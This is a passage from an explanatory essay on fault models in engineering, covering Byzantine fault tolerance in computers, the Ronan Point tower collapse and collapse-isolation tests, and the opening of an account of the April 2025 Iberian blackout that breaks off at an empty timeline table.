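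Kopetz illustrates the danger with a car that has no mechanical link between the pedal and the brakes. If the brakes on the left accept a faulty message and those on the right reject it, the car turns. In a simplified version, one computer reads the pedal and sends "brake" or "release" to two others, which control the left and right wheels. The system has to meet two requirements:

1. All working wheel computers act on the same command.
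2. If the pedal computer is working, they act on the command it sent.

### Why three computers are not enough

An obvious precaution is for the two wheel computers to tell each other what they received. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, show why this fails. Consider two situations in which the left computer receives exactly the same messages:

- The pedal computer works and sends "brake" to both sides. The right computer is faulty and reports that it received "release".
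- The pedal computer is faulty and sends "brake" to the left and "release" to the right. The right computer works and correctly reports "release".

In the first situation, the left computer must brake to meet the second requirement. It cannot distinguish the two situations, so it must brake in both. By the same reasoning, the right computer must release whenever the pedal computer tells it to, whatever the left one reports. So in the second situation, the left wheels brake and the right wheels do not.

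Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, proved the general result. If messages are unsigned, *n* units can always reach agreement despite *f* Byzantine faults only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

Further rounds of messages do not help, however many there are. The bound for larger groups follows from the case of three. If some method let 3*f* units tolerate *f* faults, three computers could each simulate a third of the group and so tolerate one fault among themselves, which is impossible. Approximate agreement, for example on a time to within ten minutes, is just as hard. Before Pease and colleagues published their proof, people generally assumed that three computers could tolerate one fault.

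Four computers are enough to tolerate one faulty computer. Suppose the car has a third wheel computer, for the rear. The pedal computer sends its command to all three wheel computers, and each passes on what it received to the other two. Each then follows the majority of its three reports. If the pedal computer works, at most one wheel computer is faulty, so every working one has at least two correct reports. If the pedal computer is faulty, all three wheel computers work, so they have the same three reports and make the same choice. Tolerating *f* faults this way takes *f* + 1 rounds of messages.

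Digital signatures remove the limit on faulty units, because the other units can detect when a faulty unit alters a message. If the pedal computer signs both "brake" and "release", the wheel computers exchange the two signed commands and fall back on a default. If faults are random rather than malicious, a simple check code can replace the cryptographic signature.

Designers can therefore use fewer computers if they assume that faults are less severe:

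| Assumption about a faulty unit | Units needed for *f* faults | For one fault | For two faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| It falls silent | *f* + 1 | 2 | 3 |
| It may send wrong data, but the same data to everyone | 2*f* + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| It may do anything, and messages are unsigned | 3*f* + 1 | 4 | 7 |

Powell's *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality* (2004) describes GUARDS, a European design for spacecraft, railways and nuclear propulsion that could be built with two, three or four units. The four-unit version assumed arbitrary faults. The three-unit version added check codes to the messages, and the two-unit version relied on each unit to detect its own faults and stop.

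### One fault more than the limit

Suppose the pedal and rear wheel computers in the four-computer car are both faulty. The pedal computer sends "brake" to the left computer and "release" to the right one. The rear computer then reports to the left one that it received "brake" and to the right one that it received "release". The left and right computers each end up with a two-to-one majority, but for opposite commands.

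The theorem guarantees full agreement with one fault but guarantees nothing with two. The car might still stop normally with two faults, because they have to combine in a particular way for the wheels to act on different commands. If the left and rear computers simply crashed, for example, the right one would still receive the correct command. What the designers can prove drops abruptly at *f* + 1 faults, but the proof does not cover how the system actually behaves beyond its limit.

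### Calculating assumption coverage

A designer can add units to make a system less likely to exceed its limit on faulty units. Suppose that each unit has a probability of 0.001 of failing during a mission, and that units fail independently. A four-unit system exceeds its limit when two or more units fail. There are six possible pairs, so the probability is about 6 × 0.001², or 6 × 10⁻⁶. A seven-unit system exceeds its limit when three or more units fail. There are 35 possible groups of three, so the probability is about 35 × 0.001³, or 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is about 170 times lower.

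Suppose there is also a probability of 10⁻⁵ that something outside the fault model, such as a power surge or a design fault that all units share, disables the whole system.

| Units | Faults tolerated | Probability of too many faults | Total with the excluded event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 2 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 3 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Adding units cannot reduce the system's failure probability below that of the excluded event. Halving that event's probability would reduce the four-unit system's failure probability to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, almost as low as the seven-unit system's, without the extra hardware.

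Powell, a French-based researcher in fault-tolerant computing, introduced the term assumption coverage for this problem in 1992. If *X* stands for all the assumptions in the fault model, then

P(system works) = P(system works, given X) × P(X) + ε

A perfect proof makes the first factor equal to 1. The second factor, P(*X*), is the assumption coverage, which is 1 − 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ for the four-unit system. The last term, ε, is the chance that the assumptions fail and the system works anyway. Designers usually cannot calculate ε, so they can claim no more than the coverage.

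Broader assumptions have higher coverage because they rule out less, but they also require more units, and every extra unit can fail. Powell compares systems on a ten-hour mission with units that fail once in five years on average, so each unit has about a 0.00023 probability of failing during the mission. If every faulty unit falls silent, a pair of units fails with probability 5 × 10⁻⁸. Four units designed for arbitrary faults exceed their limit on faulty units with probability 3 × 10⁻⁷, about six times as high.

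The pair loses that advantage if even a few faulty units keep sending. If a share *c* of failures are of this kind, the extra risk is about 2 × 0.00023 × *c*. The two designs are equally reliable when *c* is about one in 1,750. For systems that tolerate two faults, which have either three or seven units, the break-even share is about one in 1.7 million.

Experiments can help a designer choose. When Kopetz and other researchers deliberately caused faults in computers, about one failure in 50 produced badly timed messages instead of silence. With a protective circuit, called a guardian, in each computer, the figure was about one in 1,000, which is still too many for the pair to be the better choice. With an independent guardian at the centre of the network, they had seen no such failure by 2004. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates from particular machines and cover only timing errors.

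### Byzantine faults in aircraft and spacecraft

Engineers were slow to take Byzantine faults seriously, partly because a broken computer has no motive to deceive anyone. In *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality*, Driscoll, Hall and colleagues (2003) defined a Byzantine fault without reference to intent, as any fault that presents different symptoms to different observers. They also described incidents that almost caused a type of fly-by-wire airliner to be grounded.

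An electrical signal halfway between 0 and 1 is enough to cause a Byzantine fault. On 13 May 2008, while a Space Shuttle was taking on fuel for mission STS-124, one of its four main computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later, a second computer also disagreed, and the launch team had to stop the countdown. During troubleshooting, the remaining two also began to disagree, so no two computers agreed.

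All four computers were working. NASA's *Test Stories* traces the fault to a cracked diode in a box that sent them data. The crack made the diode behave like a capacitor, which weakened the first bits of each message. Only some receivers were sensitive enough to read the weak bits, and fewer could as the crack widened. By the 3*f* + 1 rule, four computers could have tolerated this fault if they had exchanged and compared their data correctly, but the programs that handled disagreements had design errors.

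In *Murphy Was an Optimist*, Driscoll warns against letting computers vote each other out of a system, because a Byzantine fault can make working computers exclude one another. He considers it safer for a computer to shut itself down, as in the Boeing 777, where processors work in pairs that check each other.

Researchers found a similar problem in TTP/C, a network for cars and aircraft based on the architecture Kopetz advocates. They bombarded one of its controller chips with heavy ions. Some hits disturbed the chip's timing, so it sent messages slightly too early. Computers with slightly fast clocks accepted these messages, while those with slower clocks rejected them.

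The network's method for synchronising clocks could have tolerated this, but it depended on another service that tracked the working computers. That service split them into two groups that could no longer communicate, and the smaller group was supposed to shut down. This worked if the fault was brief, but a persistent fault kept dividing the remaining computers, and in several tests the whole network failed. A central guardian can block the badly timed messages.

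On 14 June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 shut down as it landed at Taipei. The aircraft stopped ten metres from the end of the runway. Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, attributes the shutdown to the Byzantine generals problem. Driscoll (2021), in *A real-world Byzantine failure*, argues that the recommended fixes make a repeat much less likely but leave the underlying problem in place, so nobody can put a reliable limit on its probability.

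Designers' own experience is a poor guide to such probabilities. Driscoll estimates that a designer halfway through a career has less than 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with real systems, while requirements often call for less than one failure in 10 million to a billion hours. If the designer has never seen a particular fault in those 5,000 hours, it could still occur as often as once every 1,700 hours, at 95 per cent confidence. A designer who judges a fault "not credible" therefore has little basis for telling whether its probability is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹.

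### Protocols tuned for the fault-free case

A system can also collapse under a fault that its model includes, if the guarantee is weaker than users expect. Some internet services run on several servers that must agree on the order of their clients' requests. With 3*f* + 1 servers, a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol gives correct results even if *f* servers and any number of clients behave arbitrarily. In the 2000s, researchers competed to make these protocols faster, but measured them mainly in tests without faults.

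In *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults*, Clement, Wong and colleagues (2009) tested four leading protocols and their own, Aardvark. They measured how many requests per second each could handle, first without faults and then with one faulty client.

| Protocol | No faults | One faulty client |
|---|---|---|
| Zyzzyva | 65,999 | 0 |
| PBFT | 61,710 | 0 |
| Q/U | 23,850 | 0 |
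| HQ | 7,629 | Not measured |
| Aardvark | 38,667 | 38,667 |

Q/U's figure of zero comes from working clients that sent conflicting requests. HQ has no second figure because its prototype lacked much of the error-handling code.

The fast protocols save time by using authentication codes, which each server checks with its own key. A faulty client can attach codes that are valid for some servers and invalid for others. The servers then disagree about whether the request is genuine and have to settle it with a much slower procedure. The protocols still produce no wrong answers, but they guarantee only correctness and eventual progress, not a minimum speed.

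Aardvark's clients sign their requests, so all servers agree on whether a request is authentic. Each pair of servers also has its own network link, which stops a faulty server from blocking the others' messages. One server acts as leader and sets the order of the requests. The others require it to work at a gradually rising speed and replace it when it falls behind.

Clement, Marchetti and colleagues give results for other faults in *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Failures*. When the leader delayed its messages by a tenth of a second, PBFT fell from about 62,000 requests per second to 1,000 and Zyzzyva crashed, while Aardvark still handled about 38,000. A flood of client traffic cut Aardvark to 7,800, a fifth of its peak, and a faulty server cut it to 11,000. Q/U handled more than Aardvark with a faulty server, at 19,000, but Aardvark was the only one of the five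 systems with no crash, zero throughput or missing result.

Aardvark gives up some speed, with a peak 41 per cent below Zyzzyva's. The difference would be smaller in most real services, because the test requests required no work beyond agreeing on them. Clement and colleagues calculate that if each request took 100 microseconds to carry out, doubling the processing PBFT needs for agreement would reduce its throughput by only about 12 per cent. Aardvark's guarantees still lapse if more than *f* servers are faulty.

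### Why certification needs an exact fault model

Kopetz's argument for exactness starts with a target of about one failure in a billion hours for the critical services of a car or aircraft. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can test a finished system long enough to show that it meets the target. A typical component fails roughly a thousand times as often as the target allows, so the system has to be more reliable than its parts.

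Engineers therefore measure how often and in what ways each part fails, then calculate the failure rate of the whole. The calculation means nothing unless they have stated what counts as one part and which failures it can have. In Kopetz's scheme, the fault hypothesis states five things:

- which components fail together as a unit
- how a unit can fail
- how often each kind of failure occurs
- how the other units detect it, and how quickly
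- how long it takes to restore a unit after a temporary fault

An exact fault model can expose a weak design before anyone builds it. Kopetz treats a whole chip as one unit because everything on it shares the same material, power supply and clock. An error detector on the same chip therefore cannot count as independent protection, and a certifier can reject a safety case that relies on it.

This is a strong argument for writing down an exact fault model, but events outside the model may still be common enough to matter, so Kopetz added the never-give-up strategy. Once several computers have failed together, the system can no longer hide the fault from its users, so the aim becomes to regain control in time. For example, the system might hold the brakes in their last position while the computers restart.

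The system may have very little time to restore service. Torres-Pomales (2015), in *Overview of Risk Mitigation for Safety-Critical Computer-Based Systems*, cites a design requirement that a car's electronic steering be out of service for no more than 50 milliseconds. The system must also detect that its fault hypothesis no longer holds, which is easy if most computers stop sending data but can be impossible if two faulty computers out of four send plausible data, as in the car where each wheel's vote produced a clear majority.

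### Recovery from any state and weaker agreement

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra proposed a different response in 1974. A *self-stabilising* system returns to correct operation from any state, so its designers do not need to list the faults that might disturb it.

One of Dijkstra's examples is a ring of computers that take turns, for instance to use a shared data line. Suppose there are four, and each stores a number from 0 to 4. They follow two rules:

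- The first computer has a turn when its number equals the fourth computer's. It ends its turn by adding 1 to its own number, going back to 0 after 4.
- Each of the others has a turn when its number differs from that of the computer before it. It ends its turn by copying that number.

If all four store 2, only the first has a turn. It changes its number to 3, which gives the second a turn, and so on around the ring. If a burst of radiation changes the numbers to 2, 0, 3, 1, the second, third and fourth computers all have a turn at once. If the second acts, the numbers become 2, 2, 3, 1, and if the third acts next, they become 2, 2, 2, 1. Only the fourth now has a turn, and the ring is working correctly again. Dijkstra proved that the ring always recovers, whatever the starting numbers and the order in which the computers act.

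The guarantee does not cover the period before the ring recovers, when several computers may use the line at once. It also assumes that the disturbance ends and that the programs are intact. Those assumptions fit many faults in practice. By Kopetz's figures, temporary faults that silence a computer may occur as often as once in 1,000 hours, but permanent hardware failures occur less than once in 10 million hours. Temporary faults can leave lasting errors in a computer's memory, so Kopetz has redundant computers regularly vote on their stored data to remove those errors.

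In the 1990s, Nitin Vaidya and Dhiraj Pradhan proposed *degradable agreement*, which replaces the all-or-nothing guarantee with a two-stage one. With up to *m* faults, all working units agree as usual. With more than *m* and up to *u* faults, the working units may split into two groups, one using a preset default value and the other a single common value. If the source of the value works, the common value is the one it sent. This requires at least 2*m* + *u* + 1 units.

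With seven units, a designer has two options. The first guarantees full agreement with up to two faults and nothing beyond that. The second guarantees full agreement with up to one fault and the weaker kind with up to four. If each unit fails with probability 0.001, the second option loses its guarantee of full agreement with probability 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, about 600 times as often as the first. In return, it guarantees the weaker kind with three or four faults, which the first option does not cover.

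That exchange is worthwhile only if the default is harmless. An output device could ignore units that report the default and follow the rest. In the car, however, if some wheels braked while others followed a default of "release", that would be the failure the designers wanted to prevent.

The ordinary agreement procedure partly has this property. A lemma by Lamport and colleagues implies that if two of seven computers running the one-fault version are faulty, the other computers still use the value sent by a working source. They may disagree with one another only if the source is faulty.

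### Code that seldom runs

Preparing for events outside the fault model usually means adding code that almost never runs and may itself contain faults. If the code protects against an event with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per mission, but has a greater than 10⁻⁵ chance per mission of causing an equally serious failure when nothing is wrong, the system is safer without it.

There is good evidence for this concern. *Software Robustness* (2009) observes that engineers seldom specify or test error handling well, partly because they cannot reliably trigger most errors. According to NASA, when redundant computers disagree, the immediate cause is typically a poorly designed mechanism for detecting and isolating faults. Clement and colleagues found that programmers often did not handle every special case that the fast protocols created.

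The usual answer is *fault injection*, in which engineers deliberately cause faults and observe the response. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, combine the results with data on how often faults occur to estimate a system's dependability. If about 3,000 injected faults cause no failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 would escape. To show that fewer than one in 1.7 million would escape, the break-even share for three silent units against seven, they would need about 5 million injected faults with no failure. That is feasible, since Kopetz reports millions of such experiments over more than ten years, using software, radiation, simulated chips and disturbances to chip pins.

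These figures are valid only if the injected faults resemble real ones. Engineers often inject faults they have thought of, so their tests have the same gap as the fault model. Radiation is less selective because particles strike at random, and in TTP/C it produced a timing fault that split the network. But irradiating a controller chip would not have revealed what a cracked diode could do to the Space Shuttle.

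Designers can also make recovery code run often. Aardvark's servers change their leader regularly even when nothing is wrong, so the procedure for removing a faulty leader runs often. Each change briefly delays new requests, but throughput in the tests was about 39,000 requests per second with or without the changes. Dijkstra's ring has no separate recovery code, because the two rules that pass the turn along also repair the ring.

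## Buildings that lose a column: Ronan Point and collapse isolation

A group of voting computers can survive a fault because the working units take over from the faulty one. Similarly, a building that loses a wall or a column relies on its other parts to carry the load that the missing part supported. At Ronan Point, a tower of flats in east London, the other parts could not carry that load, and a gas explosion in one flat on the 18th floor brought down a whole corner of the building on 16 May 1968.

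### How one explosion brought down a corner

Ronan Point had 22 storeys of flats on a concrete podium. Its builders stacked large factory-made concrete wall and floor panels, without a frame of beams and columns.

According to Building's *What went wrong and why* (1968), the official inquiry traced the gas leak to a faulty nut on a cooker's hose. The gas exploded when a tenant lit a match at about 5.45 in the morning. The explosion blew out the end wall of the living room and bedroom, which held up the corner of the floor above. The storeys above then fell, and their weight and impact broke the floors below, down to the podium.

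The collapse killed four people and injured 17, one of whom later died (Pearson and Delatte, 2005, *Ronan Point Apartment Tower Collapse and its Effect on Building Codes*). It could easily have killed more. Below the 16th floor only the living rooms fell, and most tenants were still in their bedrooms (Somes, 1973, *Abnormal Loading on Buildings and Progressive Collapse*, a study for the US National Bureau of Standards). Three of the four flats directly above the explosion were empty.

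The joints between the end wall and the floors contained some steel but relied partly on friction, according to the Building Research Establishment's *The structure of Ronan Point and other Taylor Woodrow-Anglian buildings* (1985). Friction increases with the weight on a joint. The lowest of these joints carried 21 storeys, or about 500 tonnes. The joint at the top of the 18th-floor wall carried only four storeys, roughly a fifth as much, and an explosion that pushes up the ceiling takes some of that weight off the joint.

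Most of the energy in the collapse came from the building itself. The tower weighed about 11,000 tonnes, and about 9 per cent of its volume fell. If that part stood 30 metres above the ground on average, its fall released about 300 megajoules. For comparison, Somes quotes a figure of 20 kilograms of TNT, or about 84 megajoules, for the energy in the most explosive mixture of gas and air in a room of 30 cubic metres.

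Engineers call a collapse *disproportionate* if it is much larger than the damage that started it. The American Institute of Steel Construction published the argument that virtually every collapse is progressive in some way, and that engineers should therefore focus on preventing disproportionate ones (AISC, 2004).

### An explosion outside the calculations

The designers had calculated the effects of wind and the weight of the building, its occupants and their belongings. Their fault model did not include an explosion or the loss of a wall from any cause. According to a draft minute to the prime minister in The National Archives' *Ronan Point collapse*, the inquiry found that the people responsible for such towers had not considered this kind of collapse.

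The inquiry blamed a "blind spot" and a belief that any building that met the regulations must be safe. A European concrete committee had already warned in 1967 that large-panel buildings could collapse progressively.

The housing minister told MPs that the collapse was inherent in the design and not due to faulty workmanship (Hansard, 1968). Pearson and Delatte describe both the design and the construction as deeply flawed. When consultants drilled into the joints of one end wall in 1984, they found that the mortar filled only about half the width on average. Those gaps reduced the tower's safety margin under ordinary loads, but solid mortar would not have given the upper floors another support once the wall had gone.

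How likely such a collapse was remained in dispute. The inquiry used records showing that gas explosions caused structural damage in about 3.5 of every million homes with gas each year. For 110 flats over 60 years, this gives

3.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 110 × 60 = 0.023

or a 2.3 per cent chance of at least some structural damage. A correspondent in the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Progressive collapse* objected in 1982 that the true figure was 40 times lower, and that only about one unstrengthened block in 2,000 would suffer Ronan Point's fate in 60 years. The two estimates partly measure different things, because many damaging explosions would not remove a load-bearing wall near the top of a tower. In 1985 the Building Research Establishment knew of no other progressive collapse of an occupied large-panel tower anywhere in the world.

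Somes estimated that at least 702 bombs, gas explosions, exploding cargoes and vehicle impacts hit American homes with significant force each year. A rule written only for gas would leave out most of these events. If each could bring down part of a vulnerable tower, the residents' risk of dying in a collapse would be comparable to their risk of dying in a fire.

### Ties, alternative load paths and key elements

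In August 1968, the government told councils to cut off the gas to blocks that seemed vulnerable. Later that year it issued standards for strengthening them, and in 1970 it added rules for buildings of five or more storeys to the building regulations. Three methods have become standard, and the Scottish Government's *Building Standards technical handbook 2017* (2017) includes all three.

The first is to tie the building together with continuous steel through its floors, walls and columns. If a column disappears, the floor above can sag and hang from the steel like a cable. One American rule, which Makoond, Setiawan and colleagues (2024), in *Arresting failure propagation in buildings through collapse isolation*, used for their own test building, sets the strength of an internal tie at

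F = 3 w L

*w* is the floor load per square metre, *L* is the distance between columns, and the result is the force per metre of floor width. With a load of 7.5 kilonewtons per square metre and columns 6 metres apart, the force is 135 kilonewtons, the weight of about 14 tonnes. The formula for a hanging cable gives the same pull for a floor that spans two bays and sags by a sixth of *L*, or 1 metre.

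The second method is to provide *alternative load paths* by which loads can reach the ground. In a procedure called *notional removal*, the designer removes one column or one length of load-bearing wall in the calculations, checks that the rest of the building stays up, and repeats this for every such part on every storey. In the Scottish handbook, the floor area at risk may not exceed 15 per cent of the storey or 100 square metres, whichever is less, and the damage may not spread beyond the adjacent storeys.

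If removing a part would cause more damage than that, the designer uses the third method and makes it a *key element*, strong enough to survive the accident. British codes require a key element to withstand 34 kilonewtons per square metre (kN/m²). According to the Building Research Establishment, officials chose this figure as a practical target because they had no conclusive data. Gas explosions in buildings rarely exceed 20 kN/m², since windows break and release the pressure, but an ideal mixture in a sealed room could reach about 700 kN/m². A court later put the Ronan Point explosion at 84 kN/m², although an appeal court considered it unusually violent for a home. A key element designed for exactly 34 kN/m² might therefore have failed at Ronan Point.

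Builders strengthened Ronan Point to withstand only 17 kilonewtons per square metre, because ceiling slabs would have failed at higher pressures. The council also kept piped gas out of the building. In 1984, consultants estimated that strengthening the tower to withstand about 69 kilonewtons per square metre would cost £845,000. The council decided to demolish it, subject to the cost.

### What notional removal leaves fixed

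In notional removal, the designer removes a column on paper and does not have to know whether a bomb, a lorry or a gas explosion destroyed it. The method therefore depends much less on a list of causes than the key-element method does, but it still specifies the size of the initial damage, usually one column at a time.

For a reinforced concrete wall, the Scottish Government's *Building standards technical handbooks* limit the length removed in the test to 2.25 times the storey height. Ronan Point's storeys were about 2.5 metres high, so the limit would be about 5.6 metres. Its eastern end walls were 8.6 metres long, with three panels on each storey. The Building Research Establishment judged that the strengthened tower could bridge the loss of one panel and probably two, but saw a way for the wall to fail if all three were lost. A tower could therefore pass the test and still collapse after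 an explosion that removed the whole wall.

Notional removal also leaves the neighbouring parts undamaged. A real explosion strong enough to remove a wall is likely to crack the floors and joints that have to carry the load afterwards.

Later British rules partly move beyond assuming a fixed size of initial damage. New Steel Construction's *Collapse rules progress to a higher level* describes a requirement that buildings above 15 storeys or 5,000 square metres have a risk assessment covering both normal and abnormal hazards. The assessment can include larger initial damage, but only if the assessor thinks to consider it.

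### When strong ties pull the building down

Ties strong enough to hold up a sagging floor can also let a falling floor pull on columns that are still standing. In an intact building, the floors on either side of a column support it and roughly balance each other. If several columns fail on one side, the floors there fall and drag on the column, with no matching pull from the other side. With the tie strength in the example, a strip of floor 5 metres wide could pull sideways with a force of 675 kilonewtons, the weight of almost 70 tonnes. Columns are much less able to resist such a pull than to carry weight from above. If the column breaks, the floors it supports also fall and pull on the next column.

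Ronan Point's weak connections may therefore have both allowed the collapse and limited it. The Building Research Establishment noted that joints between wall panels gave way without apparent damage to the panels beside them. The 1982 correspondent described almost all of the remaining structure as in "mint condition". Better ties would probably have held up the corner after the loss of a single panel, but they might have pulled down more of the tower after a larger loss.

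Makoond and colleagues, at the Universitat Politècnica de València in Spain, looked for a connection strength between these two dangers. Their method, *collapse isolation*, requires that

force needed to bridge a small loss < strength of the connections < force that would break a column

The connections then hold after a small loss, but after a large one they break before the columns do, much as a nuclear weapon's weak link must fail before its strong link. The breaks separate the falling part of the building from the rest, which limits the spread of the collapse.

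### The full-scale test

The team built a two-storey frame, 15 by 12 metres with twelve columns, from factory-made concrete parts. The beams rested on brackets projecting from the columns. Steel dowels held the bottom of each beam to its bracket, and continuous bars along the top of the beams ran through the columns. The team sized the connections to separate under the pull of a large collapse, then checked that the columns could withstand more force than the connections could pass on.

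For comparison, they simulated a conventional version that followed current guidance on robustness. It had the same continuous bars but stronger dowels:

| | Collapse isolation | Conventional design |
|---|---|---|
| Dowels at a connection | Two, 20 mm thick | Two, 32 mm thick |
| Columns | Strengthened to outlast the connections | Sized by the usual codes |
| After a small loss of columns | Stood, in a test | Stood, in simulations |
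| After losing three columns | Half fell, in a test | All fell, in a simulation |

The researchers used more than 8,000 sandbags to load the three bays around one corner, on both floors, with 11.8 kilonewtons per square metre, almost twice the 6 that European codes specify for accidents. In the first phase, they removed the two edge columns on either side of the corner column by gradually releasing the pressure in the hydraulic jacks beneath them until the jacks no longer supported them.

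The building stayed up with very little permanent damage, although it had lost more columns than the codes require designers to consider. The beams carried the load by bending. They never sagged far enough to act like cables, which happens only after a beam has dropped by more than its own depth.

The corner column was steel and had three hinges. In the second phase, a forklift outside the building pulled it out of line, and it folded at once. The three loaded bays began to fall and dragged the rest of the frame towards them. One inner column acted as a pivot and came under much greater compression, while columns on the opposite side lifted. The bars in the connections next to the falling bays then snapped before any column failed, and the floor steel pulled loose along the same border.

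The other three bays swayed back and stayed standing. Their peak sideways movement was comparable to the design limits for an earthquake expected once in 2,500 years. Some of their steel had stretched permanently, but the team judged that people in that half of the building could have left safely.

The building would not have fallen without the heavy load. The simulations predicted that, without those three columns, it would collapse at about 7 kilonewtons per square metre, which is above the European figure for accidents. Even this loss might not have started a collapse at the European figure.

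### How far the test applies

The test is strong evidence that connections in a real frame can separate in a planned order. The evidence that conventional ties would have destroyed the whole building is weaker because it comes only from simulation. The model reproduced the test well, but the columns held in the test, while the result for the conventional design depends on how the columns break.

The first phase also removed its columns gradually. When a support disappears suddenly, the floor above picks up speed as it drops and overshoots its resting position. If the floor behaves like a spring of stiffness *k* carrying a weight *W*, it falls until the energy released equals the energy stored, *Wδ* = ½*kδ*². The drop is therefore *δ* = 2*W*/*k*, twice that after a gradual removal. The extra sandbags partly made up for this, and the removal in the second phase was sudden, but the test did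 not show what the building would do if all three columns failed together.

It covered one low building of one type. Separation between segments had already limited partial collapses at the Pentagon in 2001 and at Charles de Gaulle airport in 2004, but those buildings were also long and low. A vertical border between bays does not stop upper floors from falling on lower ones, as they did at Ronan Point. A tower made of wall panels also has no columns to protect, so its designers would need to plan for parts to fail in a different order.

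The method also accepts that part of an occupied building may fall and kill people. In the test, about 90 square metres of each floor fell. The Scottish limit for a building that size would be 27 square metres, but it applies to the loss of one column, and the test involved the loss of three. Makoond and colleagues agree that preventing any collapse is preferable and describe their method as a last line of defence, similar to Kopetz's second fault hypothesis for computers.

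The difficult cases are losses of intermediate size. Suppose people are spread evenly through a building and isolation always sacrifices half of it. If the initial loss is too large for any ties to bridge, isolation saves the half that strong ties would have pulled down. If the loss is slightly smaller, so that full-strength connections could have bridged it but the weaker ones cannot, isolation sacrifices half of a building that would otherwise have stood. Isolation saves lives overall only if the first kind of loss is more common than the second. Designers can narrow the range of losses that only full-strength connections could bridge by strengthening the columns, which allows stronger connections, but this adds cost. Makoond and colleagues call the cost of their design low.

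Choosing the border takes more analysis than conventional design. Co-author Jose Adam acknowledges in ZME Science's *How a lizard tail inspired a new building system that sheds parts* that designers must assess many possible failures with detailed simulations that few of them commonly use. His group is working on simpler procedures.

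## The Iberian blackout of April 2025: a defence plan for the wrong fault

In the Valencia test building, connections broke in a planned order so that half of the frame could fall without pulling down the rest. Similarly, when power runs short, electricity grids automatically cut off some customers to keep the others supplied. On 28 April 2025, the equipment that does this in Spain and Portugal worked as designed, but both countries still lost all their power. The blackout started with voltage that was too high, which the defence plan did not cover.

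### Frequency, voltage and reactive power

Grids carry alternating current, which in Europe goes through 50 cycles a second. This *frequency* shows whether supply matches demand. The generators in traditional power stations all turn in step. If customers take more energy than the stations put in, the difference comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls across the whole connected grid.

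Voltage, by contrast, varies from place to place. Spain's main transmission lines have a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV), but one substation may be at 405 kV while another is at 420. Voltage depends mainly on *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without doing useful work. As Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, coils take up this energy when capacitors release it. By convention, coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage. Engineers measure reactive power in megavars.

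A power line does both. Its conductors act as a capacitor, and the magnetic field around them acts as a coil. If the line carries a power *P* at a voltage *V*, then

net reactive power produced ≈ B V² − X P² / V²

where *B* and *X* depend on the line's length and construction. With typical values for 100 kilometres of 400 kV line, a line carrying 1,000 megawatts (MW) absorbs about 120 megavars, while one carrying 300 MW produces about 50. A lightly loaded line therefore pushes the voltage up.

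Reactive power is also hard to send over long distances. Moving *Q* megavars along a line of reactance *X* at voltage *V* takes a voltage difference of about *XQ*/*V*. For 300 megavars, that is about 22 kV over 100 kilometres and 68 kV over 300 kilometres. The second figure is larger than the 60 kV width of the range Spain permitted, 375 to 435 kV. Equipment that corrects a high voltage therefore has to be nearby, whereas a power station in Portugal can help correct a fall in frequency in Poland.

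### The N-1 rule and automatic load shedding

Grid operators follow the *N-1 rule*, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a power station. They check this by simulating the loss of each element in turn, much as structural engineers remove columns in their calculations. After a real loss, they rearrange the grid so that it could survive another.

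Larger losses call for *automatic load shedding*. Relays in substations measure the frequency and disconnect blocks of customers in steps as it falls. In continental Europe, the first step comes at 49 hertz and the last at 48, by which point the relays should have disconnected about 45 per cent of demand. The scheme is designed to degrade gracefully, since a small shortage of power triggers only the first step or two and more customers are disconnected as the shortage grows.

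The defence plan worked on 24 July 2021. A wildfire in southern France disabled transmission lines towards Spain, the remaining lines overloaded and disconnected, and the Iberian Peninsula separated from the rest of the European grid. The peninsula had been importing power, so its frequency dropped below 49 hertz. Relays cut off part of the load, the frequency recovered, and the operators reconnected the peninsula within the hour. Losing several lines in quick succession went beyond what the N-1 rule covers, but most customers kept their supply.

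### Two oscillations and their cure

At midday on 28 April 2025, solar and wind plants were producing about 70 per cent of Spain's electricity, much of it in the south-west. Only ten traditional power stations, few of them in the south-west, were providing *dynamic voltage control*, in which a generator continually adjusts how much reactive power it absorbs. Ten was the lowest number scheduled on any day that year, according to the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American electricity research institute.

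At 12:03, power and voltage began to oscillate across the peninsula. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica's own account, traces this oscillation to a solar plant in the province of Badajoz. A second, slower oscillation began at 12:19, in which generators in Iberia swung against those in eastern Europe.

Following a procedure agreed with their French counterparts, the operators reconnected transmission lines and reduced exports, including those to France, which fell from 2,300 to 1,000 MW. They also held the power on a direct-current link to France constant. These steps stopped the oscillations, but with more lines connected and lower exports, each line carried less power, which raised the voltage. The operators had also disconnected some *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power, while the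 oscillations were pulling the voltage down.

The remedy for the oscillations reduced the margin for a rise in voltage, much as building Fukushima Daiichi on low ground helped against earthquakes but exposed the plant to the sea. The operators saw that they needed more voltage control and asked for a gas-fired plant in Andalusia to start, but it could not be ready before 14:00.

### Ninety seconds

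The voltage was still within Spanish limits at 12:32. The times and losses below come from Bialek and from *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
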